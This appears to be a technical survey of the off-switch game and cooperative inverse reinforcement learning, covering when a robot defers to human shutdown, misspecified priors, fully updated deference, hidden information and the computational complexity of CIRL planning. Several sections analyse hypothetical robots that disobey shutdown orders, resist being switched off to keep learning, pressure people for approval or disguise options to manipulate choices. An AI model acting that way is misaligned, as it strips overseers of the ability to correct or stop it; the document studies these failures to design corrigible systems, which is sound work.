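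A common shortcut keeps only the most likely value of θ. This sets p to 1, which leaves the robot with no positive incentive to ask anyone. Its best guess about what the human wants is the same as it would be with exact updating, so a test of how often it guesses correctly would not detect that it has lost its reason to defer. Any simplification that makes the robot more certain than the evidence justifies carries this risk.

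Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because the robot will then ask when it would earn more by acting. If p should be 0.95 but the robot believes it is 0.7, it will ask a human who errs 10% of the time and earn 8.5, when acting would have earned 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that received a noisy observation of the human's preferences. The average reward was highest when the variance of the robot's belief matched that of the correct Bayesian belief. Adding more uncertainty strengthened the incentive to ask but lowered the reward. The reward fell further when the robot had more actions to choose from, because the robot has to know enough to propose a useful one.

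Ideally, the robot's uncertainty reflects what it has been able to learn. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) moves in this direction by proving the original results again for a robot that learns preferences with machine learning models, so that its uncertainty comes from the learning task.

### Repeated requests and costly answers

The off-switch game lasts for one round, so a robot that accepts shutdown gives up only the action it proposed. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds in which the robot has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly infers that this action is harmful. If the other action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 each time and the human is rational, the robot can expect 495 from staying on, asking about that action in the next round and repeating it if the human approves.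 Switching off is worth 0, so the best policy is to abandon the rejected action and disobey the order to shut down.

Freedman and Gleave's remedy is to give the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action without switching the robot off. A rational human who saw a use for the other action would say "wait". If the human orders the robot to switch off instead, the robot can infer that it has nothing better to offer and no reason to stay on.

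Longer tasks also make human error more likely, because a plan with many steps is harder to judge than a single action. The robot could ask only about small steps, but one reader of Freedman and Gleave's post objected that small steps can be hard to judge too. A person asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection could not tell what the bits would do together.

Asking about every small step also takes a lot of the human's time. If each question reduces the payoff by c, the robot in the ±10 example asks only when 10(1 − p − e) exceeds c. With p = 0.9 and e = 0.05, it stops asking once c reaches 0.5. Such a robot may still obey a person who tells it to stop without being asked. In most of Freedman and Gleave's examples, a robot that fails to defer pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility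 as a matter of degree.

### When the prior leaves out the truth

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions two assumptions behind the original result. An agent might not value learning, and one that does might still fail to learn what people actually prefer, for example because it has a bad prior.

Suppose the robot is 99.9% sure that its action is good, and the human errs 5% of the time. The human is then 19 times as likely to press the off switch if the action is bad as if it is good. By Bayes' rule, the robot is 98% sure that the action is good after one press, 73% sure after a second, and only 13% sure after a third. This calculation optimistically assumes that the human's errors are independent. Someone who has misunderstood the situation may press the switch every time. If the robot starts out 100% sure, it stays 100% sure and attributes every press to human error.

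Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a robot can have a correct prior over θ and still go wrong in this way. In Carey's game, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The human knows θ and recommends an action, but the robot decides. A risky action earns 2 − 52θ, so it gains 2 or loses 50, while a safe one always earns 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus in the robot's copy of the reward function. The faulty robot expects the risky action to earn 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever θ is, and nothing the human tells it about θ will change its choice.

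In 5% of games θ = 1, and the faulty robot loses 50 in each, which lowers its expected reward by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the expected reward is −1.05. Giving the human an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects a higher reward from staying on. It is uncertain about θ, as the theory requires, but neither value of θ gives it the true reward function.

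This doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's belief is correct. Carey objects that people need an off switch most when other parts of the system have failed, so the switch shouldn't depend on the whole prior and reward function being correct. He would prefer a small, verified module that enforces shutdown, provided the robot has no incentive to remove or avoid it. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, similarly gives deference a fixed priority over the task.

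A broader prior helps because it is more likely to include a reward function that is true or nearly true. But Carey points out that exact Bayesian reasoning over every possible reward function is intractable, so real systems will have to use approximations. A small Θ reduces the computation needed for planning but is more likely to omit the true reward function, and that omission can weaken the robot's reason to defer.

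Another reply is to have the robot test its own model. In a method proposed by Milli and colleagues, the robot follows orders for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it obeys from then on. Carey describes a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human keeps ordering the good action, and the robot's model appears to predict this perfectly. After the trial, the robot acts on its own judgement and performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to do so. The test detects only errors that show up as bad predictions in the robot's own description of the world.

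### Deference after the robot has learned all it can

Even before the robot finishes learning, it may be able to get information without letting the human control the off switch. Suppose the robot in the ±10 example can judge whether its action is good by studying records of the human's past choices, and that this judgment is wrong with probability d. If it acts on that judgment, it earns 10(p − d), compared with 10(p − e) from asking, so it prefers the records whenever d is below e. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information. With other sources, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide what to do.

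Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, develops this point. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and relays an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell. In its example, an AI thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI now thinks people want red paperclips or yellow staples, but doesn't know which.

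If the AI guesses, it has an even chance of being right. It may therefore prefer to let the programmer switch it off, because people would then pursue what they want themselves, and that only has to be worth half as much to the AI as a correct guess. Yudkowsky argues that the AI would do better to resist shutdown, find out which of the two outcomes people want, and then produce it. The AI can also foresee that it will eventually know enough to act alone, which gives it a reason to protect itself now. In the example, none of the three possibilities is what people really want, so further learning only makes the AI settle on a wrong answer.

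Russell replied that an AI could become certain of a very bad reward function only if its prior gave zero probability to all the better ones. Even if the prior leaves out the true reward function, as long as it includes one that would give people 99.9% of the reward they could have had, people would probably still be much better off than without the AI.

Russell also pointed out that "do nothing and keep observing" is itself an action in the off-switch game. Unless the AI is already certain what the human would decide, it does better to ask before taking that action too. The human might object if, for example, the AI is blocking a railway track while it watches. If continued observation is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with it.

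Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximises the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. He expects this average to be far from human values for any learning rule people currently know how to write down. People would never need to switch off an AI with a perfect rule, but an AI with an imperfect rule would still not let anyone correct the rule.

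Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much it helps to specify a rule for learning human values when nobody can specify the values themselves. Russell compared specifying the rule to writing an algorithm for square roots, which is much easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepted that a correct rule is probably far simpler than a full description of human values, but said this doesn't mean anyone knows one.

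Astral Codex Ten suggests that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that it can't correct. The rule "e below 1 − p" supports this reading. If the robot's prior includes the truth and its evidence is good, p approaches 1 only for beneficial actions, so when the robot stops asking, the human's mistakes would do more harm than the human's corrections would prevent. If the prior omits the truth, p can approach 1 for a harmful action, and the robot stops deferring when a correction would be most valuable. Deference that comes from uncertainty ends in both cases once the uncertainty is gone, but this problem of fully updated deference is serious for a robot with a misspecified prior and mostly harmless for one with a good prior.

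### A robot that sees what the human does not

All of this has assumed that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption while keeping the human perfectly rational and questions free. In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which. The code is of a legacy or modern type, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code earns:

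| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code earns 0. If the assistant always asks, the human has to answer without knowing the type of code. With version 1.0, running it earns −1 on average, so the human should say no. With version 2.0, it earns 2 on average, so the human should say yes. The pair's expected reward is then 1. That rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This is the only optimal policy pair. So half the time the assistant runs the code without asking, even though it shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational.

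Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the robot's observations add nothing to what the human's observations reveal about the world. The original result can therefore hold even when the human doesn't know everything. If the human's observations add nothing to the robot's, never asking is optimal.

Between these extremes, a robot may defer less to a better-informed human. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the human at first sees only the digit before the point. The best assistant then always asks, and the pair's expected reward is 1. When the human can see the full version number, the best assistant stops asking about one of the two types of code, and the expected reward rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it still always asked.

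If the assistant can report everything it has seen, always asking is optimal again. In the main file-deletion example, full reporting raises the expected reward to 2, the highest possible. Partial communication is less reliable. The researchers construct games in which giving the assistant one more message takes it from always asking to almost never asking.

By definition, these optimal pairs maximize the model's reward. Garber and colleagues point out that this reward may not capture everything people care about. The loss of deference matters most when the reward leaves something out.

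The robot may also control what the human sees. Emmons and colleagues, whose assistants sometimes hide information to communicate, found two further reasons for hiding it. One is that people make mistakes. In their example, a person must choose between two settings for a computer command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 who reads the manual earns 3.86 on average, partly because they choose wrongly 27% of the time when the difference is 1. A human who reads the summary knows only that the better setting is worth 4 on average, so they make fewer mistakes and earn 3.93 on average. An assistant that maximises the human's reward will therefore offer the summary.

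The other reason to hide information is to learn what the human wants. For example, a person may be choosing between two computers built for ordinary processing while the assistant wants to know whether they would prefer one built for graphics processing. The assistant can disguise one of the computers as a graphics machine and watch which one the person picks. The person loses an accurate view of their options, but the assistant can serve them better later. The assistant doesn't need this trick if it and the human can tell each other everything they know. Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to hide anything when both players follow a suitable optimal pair of strategies.

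If the robot has private observations, its belief over θ can also no longer replace the history, because the human can't work out what the robot believes. In the fully observed game, the human can do this because they have seen everything the robot has seen.

The file-deletion example shows the difficulty. The version number is θ, and the assistant considers both versions equally likely whichever type of code it has. Yet the human's best answer depends on the assistant's policy for code that the human can't see. If the assistant asks only about modern code, a human with version 1.0 should say no and one with version 2.0 should say yes. If it asks only about legacy code, the answers should be reversed.

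The players must therefore also track what the robot may have seen and what the human can infer about it. As Emmons and colleagues note, this makes the game as general as a two-agent Dec-POMDP, and finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard. A planner that uses only the state and a belief over θ relies on the robot having no private information.

### Four incentives to check

A cheaper version of the CIRL game can do well on ordinary tasks and still lose the properties that made the full game attractive. Four questions can be put to each simplification:

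1. Does the robot defer while it is uncertain? In the ±10 example, it should ask whenever e is below 1 − p, with p taken from a belief that is no sharper than the evidence allows.

2. Does it seek information? It should be willing to delay or give up some reward now if what it learns will improve its later choices by more.

3. Does it read human actions as signals? Its model must make the human's behaviour depend on θ, so that an order to stop is evidence about the reward and not just an obstacle.

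4. Does it serve the true reward and not a measured stand-in? A robot that earned points for each approval would gain by pressuring people to approve harmful actions. In the off-switch game, a forced approval has no value. If the human says "go ahead" whatever the action is worth, asking earns 10(2p − 1), the same as acting, and the robot loses the 10(1 − p − e) that an honest answer would have added.

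## Where the cost of the full game comes from

Any deference or curiosity the robot gets from the game comes from an optimal policy pair, which has to be computed. Because a CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP, any algorithm that solves every Dec-POMDP can compute the pair. But the worst-case running time of such an algorithm depends on the hardest Dec-POMDPs, and CIRL games may not be among them.

### What the general result settles

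Part of Bernstein and colleagues' proof that finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete shows that the problem belongs to NEXP. To prove that two agents can earn an expected reward of at least K, it is enough to give a pair of policies that earns it. Each policy lists an action for every history the agent might observe, so writing down the pair and computing its expected reward takes at most exponential time. This upper bound also applies to CIRL games because they are Dec-POMDPs.

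The hardness half of the Dec-POMDP result does not carry over to CIRL, because the tiling proof requires two agents who each see a grid position hidden from the other, and a CIRL robot sees nothing that the human doesn't see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method with an "NEXP-hard bound" that comes from reducing a CIRL game to a Dec-POMDP, but a reduction in that direction can only give an upper bound on the game's complexity.

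A special case can be much easier to solve than its general class. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) gives examples among Dec-MDPs, which are Dec-POMDPs whose agents could work out the whole state by pooling their current observations. If neither agent's actions affect what happens to the other or what the other sees, the problem drops to NP-complete. If the agents also share a single goal state and every action carries the same penalty, it drops to P-complete. Adding goal states alone leaves the problem NEXP-complete. How hard a CIRL game is to solve therefore depends on its own structure, above all on what each player knows.

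### The coordinator

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) shows how to turn a team's problem into a problem for one decision-maker by using what the team members know in common.

In one example, two controllers each choose between two actions. Both see a common signal, and each also sees a private signal. Every signal is either 0 or 1. A controller's strategy must pick an action for each of the four combinations of signals it could see, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and there are 16² = 256 pairs to compare.

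Suppose a coordinator sees only the common signal and gives each controller a table that says what to do for each private signal. There are four possible tables per controller, hence 16 pairs of tables. The coordinator can choose the best pair for a common signal of 0 separately from the best pair for a 1. That takes 16 + 16 = 32 comparisons, and the result is as good as the best of the 256.

For a problem with many steps, the construction has five stages:

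1. Introduce a coordinator who knows everything the controllers share and nothing that is private. At each step, the coordinator gives every controller a table from private information to actions, which Nayyar and colleagues call a prescription.

2. Show that the coordinator faces a POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the state of the world and all the controllers' private information. Its actions are sets of prescriptions, and its observations are whatever the controllers add to their shared knowledge.

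3. Apply the standard theory of POMDPs. The best prescriptions depend only on the coordinator's belief about the hidden state, and an algorithm can compute them backwards from the last step.

4. Show that the two problems have the same solutions. The coordinator can copy any strategies the controllers might use by issuing the tables that those strategies imply. In the other direction, the controllers can do without a coordinator. Each of them has all the shared knowledge, so each can work out which table the coordinator would have issued and look up the right row.

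5. Translate the coordinator's optimal policy back into one policy per controller.

The construction can still produce a hard problem, because private information can accumulate. Suppose two agents each make a private yes-or-no observation at every step and remember all of their own observations. The coordinator's hidden state has to include these memories, so after ten steps it has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible values for every state of the world.

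### One secret that never changes

The only private information in a CIRL game is θ, which stays fixed, so private information doesn't accumulate over time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to prove that the coordinator's hidden state is the pair (s, θ), which has |S|·|Θ| possible values. The kitchen example has three states and two meals, so its hidden state has six values, however long the game lasts.

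The robot has no private information, so its prescription is a single action aᴿ. The human's prescription is a decision rule δ, a table giving an action for each possible θ, such as "take rice for curry and bread for soup". Each coordinator action is therefore a pair (δ, aᴿ).

The proof in Hadfield-Menell's thesis follows stage 4 above. For any human policy πᴴ and shared history h, the coordinator can issue the rule δ(θ) = πᴴ(h, θ), which makes the human act exactly as πᴴ would for every θ. Conversely, a human who knows the coordinator's policy can compute δ from h and apply it to the true θ. The robot can likewise compute its own action from h.

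The robot's belief can therefore replace the history. The coordinator knows what the robot knows, so they hold the same belief. The state is visible, so the only uncertainty is about θ, and the human can track the robot's belief too. Hadfield-Menell explains that agents in a general Dec-POMDP may need beliefs about one another's beliefs, which is why those problems take so much computation to solve.

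The theorem guarantees that *some* optimal pair depends only on the state, θ and the robot's belief, but not that the robot's best response to every human has this form. For example, if a person stops cooperating once the robot has interrupted them three times, the robot has to count its interruptions, even though the count is no evidence of which meal the person wants. Nayyar and colleagues point out more generally that if one team member's strategy uses the whole shared history, another may need the whole history to predict it.

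### Decision rules

Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, list CIRL among the restrictions that make a general two-agent game tractable. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2016 paper that proposed CIRL, is more cautious, warning that POMDPs are already hard to solve and that the coordinator has far more actions to choose from than either player.

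A decision rule assigns one of |Aᴴ| actions to each of |Θ| parameters, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| rules. The coordinator pairs each rule with a robot action, for a total of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|·|Aᴿ| actions. Suppose the human can take rice, take bread or do nothing, and the robot can cook soup, cook curry or wait. With two meals there are 3² = 9 decision rules and 9 × 3 = 27 coordinator actions. Each further meal triples both numbers:

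| Meals | Decision rules | Coordinator actions | Two-step plans before pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 27 | 531,441 |
| 3 | 27 | 81 | 43,046,721 |
| 4 | 81 | 243 | 3.5 billion |
| 5 | 243 | 729 | 282 billion |
| 6 | 729 | 2,187 | 23 trillion |

(The last column counts the conditional plans described below.)

The growth is exponential in the number of things the human might want, which is what a designer most wants to increase. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work on assistance games used about ten reward parameters or fewer, while the game in that paper has about 10⁴⁰⁰. A planner could not store even one decision rule for that game, because the rule would have about 10⁴⁰⁰ rows.

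### Why the whole rule matters

The coordinator has to consider complete rules because the same action can mean different things under different rules. A robot that sees the human take rice becomes certain the human wants curry if the rule was "rice for curry, bread for soup", but learns nothing if the rule was "rice for both".

For a human who follows the rule exactly, the update is

b′(θ) = b(θ) / Σ b(θ′) if δ(θ) = aᴴ, and 0 otherwise,

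where the sum runs over every θ′ with δ(θ′) = aᴴ. The observed action removes some meals from consideration, and the rest keep their relative probabilities. The rule δ appears in the formula next to the action, as the prescriptions do in Nayyar and colleagues' general version.

This makes the planning circular. The best rule for the human depends on how the robot will reply to each action, the robot's reply depends on its new belief, and that belief depends on the rule. The coordinator avoids this circularity by trying every rule and working out the consequences of each.

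### Beliefs

Even without the decision rules, a planner must decide what the robot should do at each belief, and a belief over |Θ| meals consists of |Θ| − 1 numbers. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the much greater difficulty of POMDPs compared with MDPs to the exponential number of possible histories, which a belief "summarises without shrinking". Each history may lead to a different belief.

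The number of beliefs that can arise depends on how the human acts. If the human follows each decision rule exactly, an action can only rule out meals. If the robot's probability of curry starts at 0.5, it can only ever be 0, 0.5 or 1. In general, one prior leads to at most 2^|Θ| − 1 beliefs, one for each non-empty set of remaining parameters, which is 63 for six meals.

This limit doesn't hold when the human is noisy, because no action rules a meal out completely. At the earlier rates of 88% and 27%, one observation moves the probability of curry from 0.5 to either 0.77 or 0.14. A second independent observation can take it to 0.91, 0.35 or 0.03, and further observations keep producing new values. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac report that planning over beliefs still takes too much computation to do while the robot is running, even with a later method that avoids searching through the decision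 rules.

### Plans that multiply

The usual exact method, value iteration, works backwards from the last step and covers every belief at once. It builds conditional plans, each of which gives the coordinator an action to take now and a further plan for each thing the human may do next.

With two meals and three actions per player, a plan for the last step is just one of the 27 coordinator actions. A two-step plan needs one of 27 actions now and one of 27 plans after each of the human's three possible actions, which gives 27 × 27³ = 531,441. There are about 4 × 10¹⁸ three-step plans. For N coordinator actions, k human actions and T steps, the number is

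N^((kᵀ − 1)/(k − 1)),

the same formula that *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives for policies in any POMDP. For ten steps it has more than 42,000 digits. If chance also affects the next state, a plan needs a branch for every combination of human action and new state, and the count rises faster still.

Value iteration describes each plan by an α-vector, a list of what the plan is worth in each hidden state. Suppose one step remains, the vegetables are chopped and only dinner counts. Cooking curry is worth 0 if the human wants soup and 10 if they want curry, so its α-vector is (0, 10). Cooking soup has (10, 0) and waiting has (0, 0). A plan's value at a belief is the average of its entries, weighted by the probability of each state. If the probability of curry is 0.77, cooking curry is worth 7.7, cooking soup 2.3 and waiting 0. Waiting is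 not the best option at any belief, so the planner can discard it, which is called pruning.

Pruning can remove a great deal, because the 531,441 plans contain only 1,701 different courses of action. With two meals, a decision rule can lead to at most two different human actions, so at least one of the three branches in a two-step plan is never used. If the rule assigns the two meals different actions, the human's action reveals the meal, and the next rule's entry for the other meal no longer matters. But a planner that generates all the plans before comparing them has already done most of the computation by the time it can prune.

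Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the time and memory that exact planning takes in a cooking game. Each player could prepare one of two ingredients or do nothing, so the coordinator had as many actions as in the table above. Exact value iteration took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three. With four recipes, it used up the computer's 16 GB of memory and failed. With a third ingredient, the planner had not finished after two hours. Each player then has four actions, so with two recipes the coordinator has 4 × 4² = 64 actions (the thesis mistakenly gives 32).

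The number of plans still overstates the work required. Once the human has acted, the coordinator can choose the best continuation without considering the branches that didn't happen, just as it handled the two common signals separately. A forward search from a known prior therefore considers 27 coordinator actions × 3 human actions = 81 combinations at each step, or 6,561 over two steps. In a general Dec-POMDP, the branches can't be separated this way because one agent may be unable to tell which branch the other is in.

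### How hard the multi-step game is

Solving finite-horizon POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, but the coordinator construction does not by itself place CIRL games in PSPACE. The coordinator's list of actions is exponentially long, so the construction is not a polynomial-time reduction.

However, an algorithm can do without the list by generating the decision rules one at a time, working out the value of each by looking ahead in the same way, and keeping only the best so far. At any moment it stores one rule, one robot action and a few running totals for each step it is looking ahead. This takes polynomial memory if the input lists every value of θ and the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. CIRL games of this kind are therefore in PSPACE, although the algorithm may take exponential time.

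Even a single exchange, in which the human acts once and the robot replies once, is NP-hard to solve exactly. Some related problems have stronger lower bounds. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) shows that cooperative games with hidden states are PSPACE-hard even when the agents share all their information. The proof takes an arbitrary POMDP and adds a dummy agent with only one possible action. This doesn't work for CIRL, because the robot can learn about θ only from the human's choices. If the human has only one action, the robot learns nothing about θ, and its problem becomes an MDP that it can solve in polynomial time.

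The closest result is a theorem in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014). It shows that planning for the assistant in the paper's hidden-goal MDP, where the person's policy is fixed, is PSPACE-complete even if the world itself has no randomness.

The hardness proof uses logical formulas that begin "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃…" and end with a list of clauses that must all be true. Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. In the game, the person's secret goal is one of the clauses. The person sets the "for every" variables at random, the assistant sets the others, and the assistant earns 1 if the secret clause is true. The assistant can guarantee earning 1 exactly when the formula is true.

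A CIRL human would not cooperate with this proof, because someone who shares the reward would choose values that help and not random ones. The world in Fern and colleagues' game also reacts to the secret goal, which the CIRL definition forbids. No published proof seems to cover the multi-step CIRL game directly, but a small change to their game supplies one:

- Chance sets the "for every" variables and the robot sets the others. The visible state is the latest variable and its value.
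- The human, who knows the secret clause, can either wait or claim. Claiming ends the game, and it earns 1 if the latest variable made the clause true and 0 otherwise.

The human cannot send the robot a useful signal, because the only alternative to waiting ends the game. The robot must therefore choose each value knowing only the values already set. If the formula is true, the robot can make every clause true whatever the random values are, and the pair always earns 1. If the formula is false, every robot policy has some chance of leaving a clause false. That clause may be the secret one, so the expected reward is below 1. So finite-horizon CIRL games are PSPACE-hard and, by the memory argument above, PSPACE-complete. Their worst case is as hard as that of POMDPs and probably much easier than that of general Dec-POMDPs.

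The proof requires randomness after the game starts. Without it, if both players follow fixed rules, each combination of θ and starting state leads to a single course of play. A list of these is short enough to check in polynomial time, so the problem drops to NP.

The difference between CIRL and general Dec-POMDPs is even greater over infinite horizons. Bernstein and colleagues cite a proof that infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable under several definitions of optimality, meaning that no algorithm can decide every case. Dec-POMDPs include POMDPs, so the result applies to them too, but it does not carry over to CIRL games. When the sets of states, actions and parameters are finite and the human follows the decision rules exactly, only finitely many beliefs can arise from a given prior. A discounted CIRL game is then an ordinary MDP whose states are pairs of a world state and a belief.

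For the two-meal kitchen, that MDP has at most 3 × 3 = 9 states. If the number of meals stays fixed, the work grows only polynomially with the number of world states and steps. A uniform prior over four recipes can lead to only 15 beliefs, so the failure at four recipes in Malik and colleagues' experiment was a failure of standard value iteration. No known reorganisation of the search removes the extra computation that comes from a larger Θ.

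Fixing the human's policy eliminates the decision rules, but Fern and colleagues proved that the remaining planning problem can still be PSPACE-complete. They call the games in their proof "quite pathological", because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. In realistic tasks, people usually reveal their goals sooner. Fern and colleagues then looked for restricted versions in which a simple assistant does nearly as well as one that knows the goal.

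## How hard the one-step game is, and how well it can be approximated

A planner can also save computation by accepting a policy pair that is good but not optimal. In the shortest version of the game, the human sends one signal and the assistant replies with one action. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that an efficient algorithm for this version can always find a pair that earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward, and that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

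In this version of the one-step game, the human sees θ and chooses one of k actions. The assistant sees that action and chooses one of m replies, and both players receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

### Choosing a code is a covering problem

Suppose there are six equally likely goals, and the human can send one of two signals, which have no effect on the reward. The assistant has three actions. Action A serves goals 1, 2, 3 and 4, B serves 1, 2 and 5, and C serves 3, 4 and 6. The pair earns 1 if the assistant's action serves the human's goal and 0 otherwise.

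The assistant has one reply for each of the two signals, so it can use at most two of its three actions. A greedy planner starts with A, which serves the most goals, and then adds B or C. Either adds only one goal, so the pair serves five of the six goals and earns 5/6 on average. B and C together serve all six goals and earn an average of 1.

Improving one policy at a time may not fix the greedy choice. Suppose the human sends the first signal for every goal except 5, and the assistant replies with A to the first signal and B to the second. Neither player can earn more by changing only its own policy.

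The example is an instance of maximum coverage, the problem of choosing k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn any coverage problem into an assistance game by making each element a goal, each set an assistant action, and k the number of signals. Solutions then translate both ways:

- Given k sets, assign a signal to each. The human sends the signal for the first set that contains the goal, and the assistant replies with that set. The pair earns 1 whenever the goal is in any of the chosen sets.
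- Given an assistant policy, collect its replies, of which there are at most k. Whatever the human does, the pair can earn 1 only if one of those replies contains the goal. The replies therefore cover at least as large a share of the elements as the share of goals the pair serves.

The best policy pair and the best choice of sets therefore have the same value. If the assistant randomises, an algorithm can quickly find a fixed reply to each signal that earns at least as much. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some k sets cover everything from those in which no k sets cover more than about 63%. An algorithm that always found a policy pair earning at least 64% of the best reward could tell these apart, so finding such a pair is NP-hard too.

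The one-step game can be hard because the two policies have to be chosen together. If the other player's policy is fixed, the human can simply try each signal and pick the best, and the assistant can do the same with its replies. Some one-step games avoid the difficulty, such as those where the human has a signal for every assistant action and can send it without lowering the reward.

In a single exchange, the work of planning grows exponentially with the number of actions the human can take, but only in proportion to the number of goals in Θ. A planner can list only the assistant's mᵏ policies and, for each one, work out the human's best signal for each goal. If each player in the kitchen has three actions, there are 3³ = 27 assistant policies, whether there are two possible meals or six hundred.

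### What NP-hardness implies after October 2026

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in every one-step game. P versus NP remains open, and Fortnow (2026) judged in *Open No More* that the hundreds of results OpenAI released in early October 2026 brought it no closer to a solution. The 63% limit follows from Feige's theorem, which doesn't rely on the exponential time hypothesis, so the refutation of that hypothesis doesn't affect the limit.

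The refutation does weaken the step from "NP-hard" to "takes exponential time". The hypothesis said that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time on formulas with n variables. Researchers used reductions to extend this bound to other problems. Computational Complexity gives the example of finding, among n people, k who are all friends with one another. Trying every group takes roughly nᵏ steps, and the hypothesis implied that no algorithm could do much better. Searching all mᵏ assistant policies looks similar, and the same kind of argument might have suggested that the exponent k was unavoidable.

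The premise of that argument has now been refuted. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(n log log n / √log n) time, ignoring constants in the exponent. For every c > 0, this is less than 2^(cn) once n is large enough. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model at Anthropic found another such algorithm on 16 October with no human input. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed within about a month.

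The lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis may still be true, but they need new proofs. The faster algorithm helps with another problem only if translating that problem into 3-SAT adds few variables. Coverage games in which only a few assistant actions serve each goal meet this condition, so in principle an algorithm can now solve them exactly in less than exponential time, though Szeider's calculation rules out any practical gain. Extending the speed-up to every NP problem would require a far faster algorithm for 3-SAT.

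### How an algorithm reaches 63%

The algorithm begins by writing the assistant's policy as a set of pairs, each made up of a human action and the reply to it. In the six-goal example, the best policy is {(signal 1, B), (signal 2, C)}. For a human with parameter θ, the value of a set S is

V_θ(S) = max r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), taken over the pairs (aᴴ, aᴿ) in S.

The maximum stands for the human's best response, since the human will choose whichever action gets the most useful reply. Averaging V_θ over θ gives the pair's expected reward.

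This average is *submodular*, which means that an addition is worth less when more is already there. Formally, a function f is submodular if, whenever S′ is contained in S and x is outside S,

f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≤ f(S′ ∪ {x}) − f(S′).

Adding B to an empty policy serves three goals, but adding it to a policy that already contains A serves only one more.

The planner can't include every pair, because the assistant gives only one reply to each human action. This restriction is a *partition matroid*. A matroid is a collection of permitted sets in which every subset of a permitted set is also permitted. In addition, if one permitted set is smaller than another, some element of the larger can be added to the smaller to make another permitted set. In a partition matroid, the elements are divided into groups, and a set is permitted if it contains at most a fixed number from each group. Here each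 group holds all the pairs with the same human action, and the limit is one.

Greedy choice always earns at least 63% of the best possible reward when the human's action doesn't affect the reward, but it can do worse when it does. Suppose the human chooses rice or bread, and the robot responds with soup or curry. The human is equally likely to want soup or curry, and the wrong meal is worth 0. If the human wants soup, it is worth 1 with rice and 0.9 with bread. If the human wants curry, it is worth 0.9 with rice and 0 with bread. A greedy planner first decides to answer rice with soup, because that pair is worth the most. No reply to bread can then help a human who wants curry, so the average reward is 0.5. Answering rice with curry and bread with soup would earn 0.9.

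Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore use relaxation and rounding. The relaxed problem lets the planner include a fraction of each pair, as long as the fractions for each human action add up to no more than 1. If rewards are only 0 or 1, a goal counts as served to the extent

min{1, z},

where z is the sum of the fractions on the pairs that serve it. Other rewards need a weighted sum of such capped terms. The resulting function is concave, so it has no false peaks for a search to get stuck on, and an algorithm can maximise it in polynomial time. Its maximum is at least as high as the value of the best real policy, because real policies are still allowed.

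Rounding turns the fractions into a real policy. The simplest way is to draw a reply to each human action independently, using the fractions as probabilities. The probability that no reply serves a given goal is then at most e^(−z), so the goal is served with probability at least 1 − e^(−z), which is at least (1 − 1/e) × min{1, z}. The researchers use a more elaborate method, swap rounding, which has the same guarantee.

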